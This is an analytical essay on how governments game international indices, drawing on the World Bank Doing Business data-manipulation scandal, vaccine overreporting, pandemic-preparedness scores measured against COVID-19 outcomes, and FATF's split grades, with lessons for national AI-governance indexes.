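Studies of how governments react to rankings mostly take the published scores as given. In June 2020, members of the World Bank's Doing Business team told their managers that some of the team's scores were false, and the Bank spent more than a year finding out how that had happened.

Gaming takes four forms, and each has a documented case:

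- A government can improve only what the index counts. India sped up business registration, for example, while companies went on complaining about slow courts.
- It can adopt rules that officials do not apply, which is box-ticking. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe how the research group Global Integrity gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws almost full marks and found a very wide gap between those laws and practice. They do not show that Uganda passed the laws for the sake of a rating.
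- It can report false data. When a donor paid governments for each extra child they vaccinated, official figures claimed nearly twice as many extra children as household surveys found.
- It can press the producer to change a score or a method. Chinese officials complained to the World Bank about their country's rank in 2017, and Bank staff then altered three data points in China's favour.

A government that shortens one queue or passes a law that nobody enforces has still made the change it reports, so selective reform and box-ticking need not involve lying. False reporting and pressure on the index's producer, however, can make an index wrong even about the things it measures.

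### How China's rank went from 85th to 78th

In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what the firm's lawyers learned from 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The lawyers did not check the data themselves, because the Bank's own reviewers had already confirmed the irregularities.

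China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017 its officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other managers that this rank did not reflect China's reforms. Kim replied, as he said he did to every country that complained, that the method might need updating but the government should pass reforms that would raise its rank under the existing one. On 11 October his office learned that China would fall to 85th in the 2018 edition. China's score had risen, but countries close to it had improved more.

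On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing, with China in 85th place. Kim's aides called a meeting for the next day and asked the team to calculate China's rank under other methods. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive and second-ranking official, took charge. Four days earlier a senior Chinese official had told her over dinner that she was "the responsible person" for seeing that the report acknowledged China's reforms. Bank staff considered five options over about three days.

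| Option | Effect on China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Not calculated | The team had no data for Macao |
| Use only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Higher, but similar countries would rise too | The director in charge of the index called it unworkable |
| Publish the original figures with an explanation | 85th | The same director proposed it, without success |
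| Change three of China's data points | 78th | The Bank published this version |

Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then advising Georgieva, worked with the team's managers on the version that the Bank published. According to one of those managers, they looked for data that were open to some "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One change awarded China points that the team had first withheld for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so a higher score was defensible, and no other country had a similar law, so the change would not affect other countries' scores. The other two changes concerned starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places.

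Experts disagreed about the secured-loans law. The higher mark was improper because the managers knew what rank they needed before they reconsidered the law. An AI index involves many similar judgments, such as whether a vague strategy "covers" human oversight, and an outsider might not be able to tell a biased decision from an honest one.

The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Georgieva told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign missed its goals. The director in charge of the index recalled her thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, but they think his aides probably acted to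 get a result they believed he wanted. They also warn readers not to infer that any Chinese official behaved improperly. A government can openly press the producer of an index, and the producer's staff may then change the data improperly themselves.

### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan

In August 2019 the team's draft list of most-improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then directed the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, his reason was that Jordan was under economic and social strain and the report would not be credible with Jordan at the top. He sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, who found that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for the legal treatment of debts and shortening the estimated time companies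 spent on a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed that country's figure too.

Azerbaijan lost points after Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the local professionals who supplied the data. The team confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway. He defended this by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let the team withhold credit for suspect reforms. Some of his colleagues denied that it was an established rule.

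| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Indian newspaper Udayavani reported the corrected ranks from the Bank's own review. Saudi Arabia's rank was wrong by only one place. With correct data, however, it would not have been the top improver, and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads* notes that the Bank had announced Saudi Arabia's success on the eve of an investment conference in Riyadh.

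Azerbaijan's case was not gaming, since nobody was trying to raise its score. Djankov's suspicion was still plausible, because governments do sometimes coach the people who supply data. An index producer needs some way to refuse credit for reforms that look staged. Several employees thought this refusal came from a grudge, and without a written rule and a standard of evidence, outsiders cannot tell a refusal of that kind from a careful one.

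### Paid advice and frightened staff

The Bank also sold advice to middle- and high-income countries, including advice on improving the conditions that the index measured. Saudi Arabia had a series of large contracts. Machen and colleagues conclude that Djankov probably changed the data partly to reward the country for its importance to the Bank, including those contracts. First place would have suggested that the advice was worth the money. It would also have fulfilled Djankov's prediction of big gains, which he made in a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019. Machen and colleagues do not show that Saudi Arabia asked for a false score or paid for one. Djankov said the idea that Jordan should lose first place came from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, but they denied suggesting it.

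Fundraising is the better explanation for the Chinese case. Paid advice does not explain it, because the Bank and China set up their advisory projects on the index after the 2018 edition. Even so, most of the employees the investigators interviewed raised the conflict of interest, and some said colleagues in the advisory service had lobbied them for points on behalf of client governments.

The World Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team of about 60 for *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said managers had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Team members said they complied mostly out of fear. Staff on short contracts were afraid of losing their jobs and, in some cases, the right to stay in the United States.

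The auditors also found that the team's formal checks had been improving at the time. Three people were supposed to approve each set of figures in the database. Before the Bank circulated the 2018 edition internally for comment, 37 per cent of the entries lacked a complete record of those approvals. By the 2020 edition, only one entry in 2,221 did. Staff still falsified data for the 2020 edition after the draft had circulated. Five of the nine irregularities that staff reported had passed all three checks, which are of little use if the same boss can intimidate everyone who carries them out.

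### The end of the ranking, and the denials

The Bank paused publication in August 2020. In December, World Bank (2020) corrected the data and still promised a new edition within months. Meanwhile, the Bank asked six outside economists to review the method. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, advised the Bank to keep collecting the indicators but to drop the overall score and the ranks, which they thought invited interference. The Bank instead discontinued the whole report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. World Bank (2021) attributed the decision to what the Bank had learned from the reviews, audits and investigation, and stressed that people had to be able to trust its research.

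Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said of her own role, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", in a statement published the same day (IMF, 2021). She later told IMF staff that she would ask colleagues to check data three times but never to change them. Shanta Devarajan, the director who had been in charge of the index, also disputed WilmerHale's account. He wrote that Georgieva had told him to verify China's figures without compromising the integrity of the index. Djankov said he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition. The investigators did not believe him, because they had his emails, and the Bank's door records showed that he was in Washington when he claimed to have been mostly in London.

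The IMF's executive board questioned both WilmerHale's lawyers and Georgieva twice, according to its statement on the Georgian site BM.GE. In October 2021 it decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role and expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The IMF then reviewed its institutional safeguards and announced the end of that review in June 2022 (IMF, 2022).

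The board judged only Georgieva's conduct, and by a high standard of proof, so its decision has no bearing on whether the data were false. Justin Sandefur, who wrote the Center for Global Development's account and had sat on the panel of outside economists, distinguishes two readings of the denials. The first is that the changes were innocent judgment calls, but the Bank's management had already found in December 2020 that neither the index's method nor any new information justified them. The second is that staff manipulated the data and nobody heard Georgieva order it. This reading is consistent with everything on record, and WilmerHale never claimed that she explicitly ordered the changes.

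Sandefur calls the manipulation in Saudi Arabia's favour equally troubling and thinks the investigators examined it much less closely. They found no evidence that the office of the Bank's president was involved. He asks whether they looked for any, since nothing in their report indicates whether they interviewed David Malpass, the president at the time, or read his emails.

### Chile, where the method moved and the data did not

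People often confuse this scandal with an earlier dispute. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had lost faith in the index and apologised to Chile. The newspaper reported that Chile's rank had swung between 25th and 57th since 2006, generally falling under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and rising under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. Romer said changes in the Bank's method had driven the swings and suggested that politics might have played a part.

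A few days later Romer withdrew the suggestion, saying he had seen no sign that anyone had manipulated the published numbers. He resigned twelve days after the interview. The Bank commissioned an external audit of Chile's ranking, which Kar, Pritchett and colleagues mention in their critique of the index, *Doing business in a deals world*. Nobody has proved a political motive, but Sandefur considers Romer's worry about oddly timed method changes well founded for both India and Chile. Romer later wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had shown he was right to worry about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

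A researcher can test for Chile's problem with only the published data, by recalculating every edition with one method and seeing whether the swings disappear. The same calculation would not have exposed the changes to China's data, because it would have used the false figures.

A producer can also use a sound change of method against one country. One of Djankov's colleagues had proposed a new way to score the protection of minority investors. The team normally consulted governments before introducing such a change, but Djankov put this one into the 2020 edition within weeks, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Managers later called the new method technically sound, and the team applied it to every country. The evidence of motive came from people inside the Bank, and nobody could have found it in the numbers.

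This matters for the AI indexes that have changed their methods, because a reader who sees only the ranks cannot tell whether a country rose because the method improved, because the country is better governed, or because someone did it a favour.

### Official procedures and what companies experience

Correct data can also mislead if they describe rules that nobody follows. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the Bank's index with its Enterprise Surveys. The index used experts' estimates for a standard case, while in the surveys managers of real companies reported how long a procedure had taken them. The two sources overlap on operating licences, construction permits and imports. The experts' estimates were a poor guide to what companies experienced.

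According to a summary by Alfaro and colleagues, the two sources' figures for the time needed to start a business have nearly zero correlation across countries. Some of the mismatch arises because the sources measured different things. The experts counted every step of registration, allowing at least a day for each step that a founder could not do online, while the surveys asked companies that had recently applied for an operating licence how long they had waited. The surveys also miss people who gave up. But these differences would have to be very large to hide a strong relationship.

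*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), an earlier paper on Africa, offers an explanation. It found that the gap between the law and companies' experience of it was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome. Such rules gave officials more to bargain with, and companies paid to avoid the official process. Two companies in one city could face the same law and wait for very different lengths of time, depending on whom they knew, so a single figure for the country would not describe either one's experience.

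Kar and colleagues add that the index makes a second doubtful assumption, that agencies actually examine applications before approving them. This assumption is the more serious one for oversight. Suppose a country requires a licence for AI systems that screen job applicants, but its regulator has no engineers. Some developers will get the licence in a week through a contact and others will wait a year, but nobody will have tested the software in either case. The country would still get full marks on an index that counts binding rules.

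The gap shows how much room governments had to game the index, but not that they did so, since many of the unapplied rules were older than the index.

### Official figures that rise when money depends on them

Before the scandal, Sandefur had studied false reporting with Amanda Glassman. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015) compared official statistics from African countries with household surveys, whose interviewers had no stake in the results. From 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Official coverage for that vaccine then rose relative to the survey figures. Coverage for measles, for which Gavi paid no such reward, did not show the same pattern.

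Stephen Lim and colleagues had estimated the overcounting in a 2008 *Lancet* paper. By official counts, governments in the scheme had vaccinated 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, and would have owed about $150 million based on the surveys.

Surveys have errors too, because parents forget and vaccination cards get lost. But there is no reason to expect those errors to grow in the year a payment starts, or to affect one vaccine more than another, so the comparison with measles makes the case persuasive. It does not show who inflated the count, and Sandefur and Glassman's other example, primary schools, suggests that it may not have been the government. When ministries replaced school fees with grants for each pupil, official enrolment rose faster than enrolment in the surveys. Head teachers now had a reason to overstate their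 numbers, and they probably deceived the ministry first.

### The Bank's second attempt

The Bank published the first edition of a successor, Business Ready (B-READY), in October 2024, covering 50 economies. It scores each economy separately on its regulations, on the public services that help companies comply with them, and on how smoothly both work in practice, but it publishes no overall rank. For most of its ten topics, the third score draws on surveys of company managers as well as on experts. It still relies on experts alone for starting a business and for insolvency, even though the old index matched companies' experience least closely on the time it takes to start a business.

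In the first edition, economies averaged about 66 out of 100 for regulations and about 50 for public services. The old index's single score would largely have hidden this gap.

The safeguards follow some of what Alfaro and colleagues had recommended. A published manual sets out how the team must collect and check data, and the Bank releases detailed data and the tools to recalculate the scores. The panel had also wanted compulsory anonymity for experts, their random selection from a qualified pool, a ban on paid advice about scores, and a permanent outside board to replicate the results before publication. While the successor was still a plan, the Bretton Woods Project, a critic on the left, objected in *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021) that the Bank was rebranding the index without questioning whether what suits business is good for everyone else.

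There is little evidence yet on whether the safeguards work. The absence of a scandal would prove almost nothing, because the staff who altered China's data in 2017 kept quiet about it until 2020. Outsiders can use published data to check the arithmetic, but anyone who recalculated the 2018 edition from the altered figures would have ranked China 78th, just as the Bank did. Dropping the overall rank may help more than any of the procedures, because it gives governments less to lobby for.

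### How common manipulation is

Nobody can work this out from the investigations. The Bank's reviewers checked the changes that staff made to five editions after the drafts circulated. In the three most recent of those editions, they found 112 such changes, nine of which lacked a proper explanation. Staff had already reported all nine, so the audit confirmed the complaint but found no further cases. That is mildly reassuring about late changes, but it doesn't show whether any figures were already false when the drafts circulated.

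Bank employees told Alfaro and colleagues about several countries where they believed officials had instructed the local experts how to answer. There could be many such cases, but the panel had no information on how widespread the practice was and knew of none on the public record. Instructing the experts would not have taken much effort. The index had an average of about seven experts for each topic in each country, but only one or two in 14 per cent of cases, and some experts let the Bank print their names.

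Investigations also depend on surviving records and on someone complaining. The Bank wiped employees' phones when they left or changed devices, so WilmerHale could not recover messages from those phones. The investigation itself began with a complaint. If an index's staff never complain, it will not be investigated, even if its data have been manipulated.

Nine bad changes are very few compared with the roughly 490,000 data points in each edition, so almost all the data could have been sound while the results that presidents quoted in speeches were wrong.

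### The same forms in AI assessments

Which form of gaming is easiest depends on the kind of data an assessment uses.

| Data | Where AI assessments use them | Easiest form of gaming | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, strategies and policies | GIRAI, AGILE, CAIDP's index | Adopting rules that nobody applies | Budgets, staff lists, inspection records |
| Counts of activities | GIRAI's government initiatives | Doing only what counts, such as workshops | Grading each activity by its results |
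| National statistics | The IMF's index, UNESCO's numerical questions | Reporting false figures | Independent surveys of households and companies |
| Answers from officials | UNESCO's RAM | Leaving out or softening bad news | Team members from outside government, requests for documents |
| The producer's own judgments | CAIDP's metrics, the choice of weights in any index | Pressing the producer | A public log of late changes, with reasons |

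Box-ticking is the most likely of these in AI oversight, because assessments give so much weight to written policy and a government can tick boxes without deceiving anyone. Falsifying a law is hard when the assessment's producer links to the text. Statistics are easier to falsify, but most of those in AI assessments come from datasets that governments compile for other purposes, and a ministry would gain little by inflating the number of broadband subscribers to raise its country's score in the IMF's assessment. The Gavi case suggests that governments could have more reason to falsify statistics if a donor began to tie funding to scores.

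Pressure on the index's producer is harder to assess. A small institute that publishes an AI index has no capital increase to protect, but it may need access to ministries, partners in each country or paying clients. It is also unlikely to have an auditor general or an ethics office to which a junior researcher could complain. GIRAI depends on researchers who live in the countries they assess, and some of them may have as much to fear from an angry ministry as the lawyers and accountants who answered the Bank's questions.

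Levy Yeyati's and Erkkilä's studies of the indexes report no cases of falsified AI readiness data, and neither do the main producers' published methods. This is weak evidence that the data has not been falsified, because neither the researchers nor the producers were looking for falsification, and their methods would not have caught what happened to China's score in October 2017.

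## Comparisons of scores with later performance

An index can contain accurate data and still be a poor guide to how governments perform. The most direct check is to compare countries' scores from before an emergency with how well they then coped. AI assessments are too new for this, but researchers have done it for pandemics, because COVID-19 tested nearly every health ministry in the world within a few months. For money laundering, an intergovernmental body grades each country's laws separately from their results, so anyone can compare the two.

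### Two assessments of pandemic preparedness

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and its partners compile the scores from public sources, using 96 sub-indicators in six categories. Five categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, risk environment, covers the conditions a health ministry works in, such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.

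The first edition came out in November 2019, weeks before the first reports of the new virus. Governments had no time to game it, so gaming could not explain any failure of its scores to predict performance.

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is closer to UNESCO's RAM. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (2022) describes it as voluntary and led by national governments, with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* (2022), WHO already required countries to evaluate themselves every year, but their response was unsatisfactory, and in 2016 WHO added a review by outside experts. A country gets a mark from 1 to 5 on each of 48 indicators, and a 4 means it has demonstrated the capacity. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (2018) reports that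 the median mark across 55 countries was below 4 on 43 of the 48. WHO did not design the marks for comparing countries, but researchers have combined them into a single score.

The GHS Index was partly a response to doubts about the JEE. Critics thought the JEE depended too much on self-assessment and on which countries volunteered, according to *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025). Yet *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two assessments. Researchers reading public documents had therefore put countries in much the same order as a process involving officials with inside knowledge. Both assessments may have measured preparedness well, or both may mostly have measured how rich and well run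 a country was.

### The first comparisons with COVID-19

Haider and colleagues expected countries with high scores to detect their first case sooner and to have fewer deaths per million people, but found neither. Deaths per million, which they followed until July 2020, correlated weakly and positively with scores on the GHS Index (0.31) and the JEE (0.37), so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

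Many similar studies followed. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 of them and sorted the results by outcome. In the table, one study of deaths in the population counts as both a favorable and an unfavorable result, because it found that high-scoring countries did worse early in the pandemic and better after 2021.

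| Outcome | Studies | No clear link | High scorers did better | High scorers did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases and testing | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed of transmission | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Deaths among people infected | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths in the population | 12 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovery and vaccination | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Prasiska and colleagues conclude that the index does not fully capture a country's ability to respond. Their tally is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it gives a crude early correlation the same weight as a careful later analysis. Many of the 20 studies probably share the same errors, since they all used the same index and the same pandemic. The review also treats a low number of confirmed cases as a success. But a country that tests widely confirms more cases than one that hardly tests, so good surveillance can make a country's response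 look worse on this measure.

### Preparedness and trust in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) made a much more thorough attempt in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. They used estimates of infections and deaths up to September 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that corrects official figures for under-reporting. They analysed infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, because a country might be good at preventing infections and bad at treating patients, or the reverse.

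They first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average in things its government could not quickly change. These included the season, altitude, population density and national income for infections, and age, body weight, smoking and air pollution for the fatality ratio. They then compared the adjusted figures with preparedness scores, health spending, hospital beds, corruption, trust and other features of each country, one at a time.

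The GHS Index, the JEE and their components had no meaningful relationship with infections or the fatality ratio. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death. Age alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in the fatality ratio.

Trust predicted infections better than the scores did. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections, though not a lower fatality ratio. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's level in every country below it would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 per cent. A plausible reason is that masks, distancing and quarantine depend on co-operation, and people co-operate more readily if they expect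 others to.

These are large effects to infer from a comparison of countries at one point in time. Low trust between people was closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, so the apparent effects of trust may be due to other problems. The trust surveys also did not cover some countries. Bollyky and colleagues say their study was not designed to show causes, and it left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

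They also acknowledge that the JEE and the GHS Index were meant to find gaps in a country's defences, not to predict the results of a pandemic. That is a fair defence of their designers, but a health minister deciding what to fund still needs some reason to think that filling the gaps will save lives.

### How two adjustments reversed the result

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They argued that earlier studies had gone wrong because well-prepared countries count deaths more completely and have older populations. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Two countries have 10 million people each, with 20 per cent over 65 in the well-prepared country and 4 per cent in the poorly prepared one. In a reference country, the disease kills one in 100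 people over 65 and one in 2,000 younger people.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the government reported | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths that really occurred | 19,200 | 17,600 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Real deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

On reported figures, the well-prepared country did nine times worse than the other. The two look nearly equal after correcting for under-reporting. Given the ages of its population, the well-prepared country would be expected to lose 24,000 people (2 million × 1/100 + 8 million × 1/2,000) and lost fewer, while the other would be expected to lose 8,800 and lost twice that number.

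Ledesma and colleagues compared countries' scores on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with IHME's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. The correlation was 0.11, which could easily be chance. They then adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the deaths it would have had at American rates for each age group. After this adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. The relationship held after they allowed for national income.

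Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that governments in rich countries reported about 75 per cent of COVID-19 deaths and those in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. They then compared countries 300 days into their epidemics, adjusting for income. Countries with a 10 per cent higher GHS score reported 9 per cent more deaths per person. After correction for under-reporting, they had 1 per cent fewer deaths per person, and after correction for age as well, 10 per cent fewer. Only the last figure comes close to statistical significance.

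The adjustments are sensible and they change the result, but whether the new result is right depends on the death estimates. Most of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia have no complete count of deaths, so IHME fills the gaps with a statistical model that predicts deaths from other facts about each country. If some of those facts reflect the quality of health care or government, the model will create part of the link between poor preparedness and high mortality.

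The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimates from WHO and from *The Economist*. In countries with low GHS scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too heavily on official counts, and they point to a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as the authorities had reported. They may be right, but a result that appears with only one of three sets of estimates doesn't "confirm" the value of preparedness, as they say it does. Three of them worked at NTI, which helps produce the index, although the paper declares no competing interests.

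Their results for individual parts of the index are perhaps more useful than the overall score. The correlation with age-adjusted deaths was −0.60 for government effectiveness, but −0.23 for having a national emergency plan, −0.12 for exercising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Risk environment was the only category whose relationship with deaths held in all three sets of estimates. General competence seems to have predicted deaths better than most of the items written specifically for pandemics. The United States had the highest GHS score in the world, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked only 41st on age-adjusted deaths and 30th on risk environment.

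The conflict with the study of 177 countries is harder to explain because Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates and adjusted for age. One difference in method that probably matters is that they tested infections and the fatality ratio separately. If preparedness cut each by 10 per cent, deaths would fall by 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is easier to detect than a 10 per cent fall in either.

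They also adjusted infections and fatality for income, but not the preparedness scores they compared them with. This makes any real effect of preparedness look smaller. If preparedness and income had a correlation of 0.7, for example, the estimate would be about half the true effect (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Ledesma and colleagues avoid this problem by putting income and preparedness in the same regression. Both differences make the earlier finding of no relationship less conclusive, though neither shows that preparedness saved lives.

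### Later studies with better outcome data

To avoid modelled deaths, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores and a complete monthly record of deaths from 2015 to 2024. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. But advanced economies averaged about 58 on the index and emerging economies about 47. When Jang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

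They conclude that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts mortality among similar countries. That fits the strong results for risk environment, which, along with early detection, also stood out in their own analysis of 2021. But splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few countries and a narrower range of scores in each, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where the dispute over the death estimates matters most.

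Headley and colleagues thought COVID-19 death rates were too unreliable to compare, so they looked at whether countries kept up routine childhood vaccinations, which governments have reported to WHO and UNICEF in a standard way for decades. They removed vaccination from the GHS index so that the scores would not include the outcome being tested, then compared changes in vaccination in 22 countries that scored 57 or more with changes in 169 countries that scored lower.

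Average coverage fell from 92.9 per cent before the pandemic to about 92.5 per cent in 2020–2022 in the high-scoring group, and from 86.3 to 83.0 per cent in the other group. After adjusting for income group and region, Headley and colleagues credit high scores with preventing a fall of 0.91 percentage points a year. That is about a third of the unadjusted difference between the two groups' declines; the other two thirds were associated with income group and region.

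The design is better than a comparison at a single point in time because it compares each country with its own past. The threshold is its weak point, because Headley and colleagues tried every possible threshold and reported the lowest at which they found a protective effect, which makes a chance result more likely. Of the 22 countries above the threshold, 19 were high-income and none was poor, so the study provides little evidence about whether a poor country would gain from raising its score.

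Preparedness scores match outcomes better for ordinary diseases. PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, reports that the share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for each additional 10 points on the 2019 GHS Index. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (2024) found that the JEE predicted deaths from other infections better than deaths from COVID-19 in 96 countries. Income confounds these comparisons too, because rich countries have fewer such deaths for many other reasons, such as clean water. Still, every year cholera and measles test the laboratories and clinics that the assessments count.

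Countries with high scores probably had somewhat fewer COVID-19 deaths than the ages of their populations would predict, but much of this difference seems to reflect wealth and competent government. No study has convincingly shown that a country that raised its score by adding plans and committees had fewer deaths as a result.

### Separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began assessing countries under a new method in 2013. Experts from several other governments review a country's laws, visit the country, and publish a detailed report with two sets of grades.

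In a FATF assessment, each country gets two sets of grades. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the laws, regulations and powers that FATF's 40 Recommendations require, and grade it on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they check whether the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as supervising banks properly or depriving criminals of their profits, and grade each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with a fully compliant confiscation law can still get a low grade for depriving criminals of their profits.

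FATF (2022) gives the share of grades in the top two categories for the 120 countries and territories assessed by the end of 2021.

| Group | Laws and powers | Results | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% | 42 |
| Members only of FATF's regional partner bodies | 73% | 14% | 59 |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% | 55 |

FATF writes in its summary that 76 per cent of countries have satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations. That figure is an average of grades, so a country with good grades on 30 of the 40 Recommendations could contribute to it without having implemented the rest.

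Timing also explains part of the gap. When a country passes a missing law, FATF raises its technical grade, but the effectiveness grades in these figures all date from the original visit. On the first Recommendation, which covers assessing risks, 42 per cent of countries outside FATF's own membership had a good technical grade when the assessors first reported, and about 70 per cent had one after the updates. Only 19 per cent had a good effectiveness grade for the matching outcome. The gap was therefore about 23 points at the time of the assessments and roughly 50 points in the published comparison. Some of those countries may have used their new laws well since then, but the figures would not reflect it.

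Even so, updates would not explain the wide gap in some areas. About half of the countries had adequate laws on who really owns companies and trusts, but only 9 per cent were getting substantial results from them. Only 10 per cent effectively supervised banks and other businesses, which is the task most like an AI regulator's.

FATF itself concludes that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results. The timing of national risk assessments fits this. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed their latest one within a year of the assessors' visit, and for more than half of the countries it was their first. A government that writes a risk assessment shortly before an inspection may be doing it for the inspectors, but it may also be doing useful work that it would otherwise have put off. FATF says low grades often came about because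 governments had not yet had time to act on what they had learned.

### Laws passed under threat of a public list

FATF also names countries with serious weaknesses on two public lists, usually called the black list and the grey list. A country can come under review for weak laws, for example if 20 or more of its 40 technical grades are in the bottom two categories. It can also come under review for weak results, for example if six or more of its 11 effectiveness grades are low. FATF then agrees an action plan with the government. By 2022 it had publicly named more than 80 countries and territories, and over 60 of them had done enough to be removed from the lists.

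In a 2019 article published alongside *The Power of Ranking*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than unlisted ones to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. She attributed this largely to banks and investors, who treat a listing as a warning. Scores for AI oversight lack this market pressure. The comparison between listed and unlisted countries is imperfect because FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have the most laws left to pass.

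Like the research on trafficking laws, Morse's study measures legislation. FATF reports that technical compliance rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent, and credits its assessments and follow-up, but it has no similar series for effectiveness. The lists seem good at getting laws passed, but there is much less evidence that they reduce money laundering. FATF appears to recognize this problem, since it has designed its next round of assessments to be more frequent and to follow up on results.

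### Applying the lessons to AI

FATF's two grades would be the easiest thing for AI assessments to copy. GIRAI adds points for documents to points for government activities, so the overall score doesn't show which of them a country lacks. With separate grades, a country might get a high grade for having the legal power to inspect AI systems and a low one for how it uses that power. The second grade would need evidence such as a regulator's inspection files, the number of staff who can test a model, and the outcomes of the last 20 complaints.

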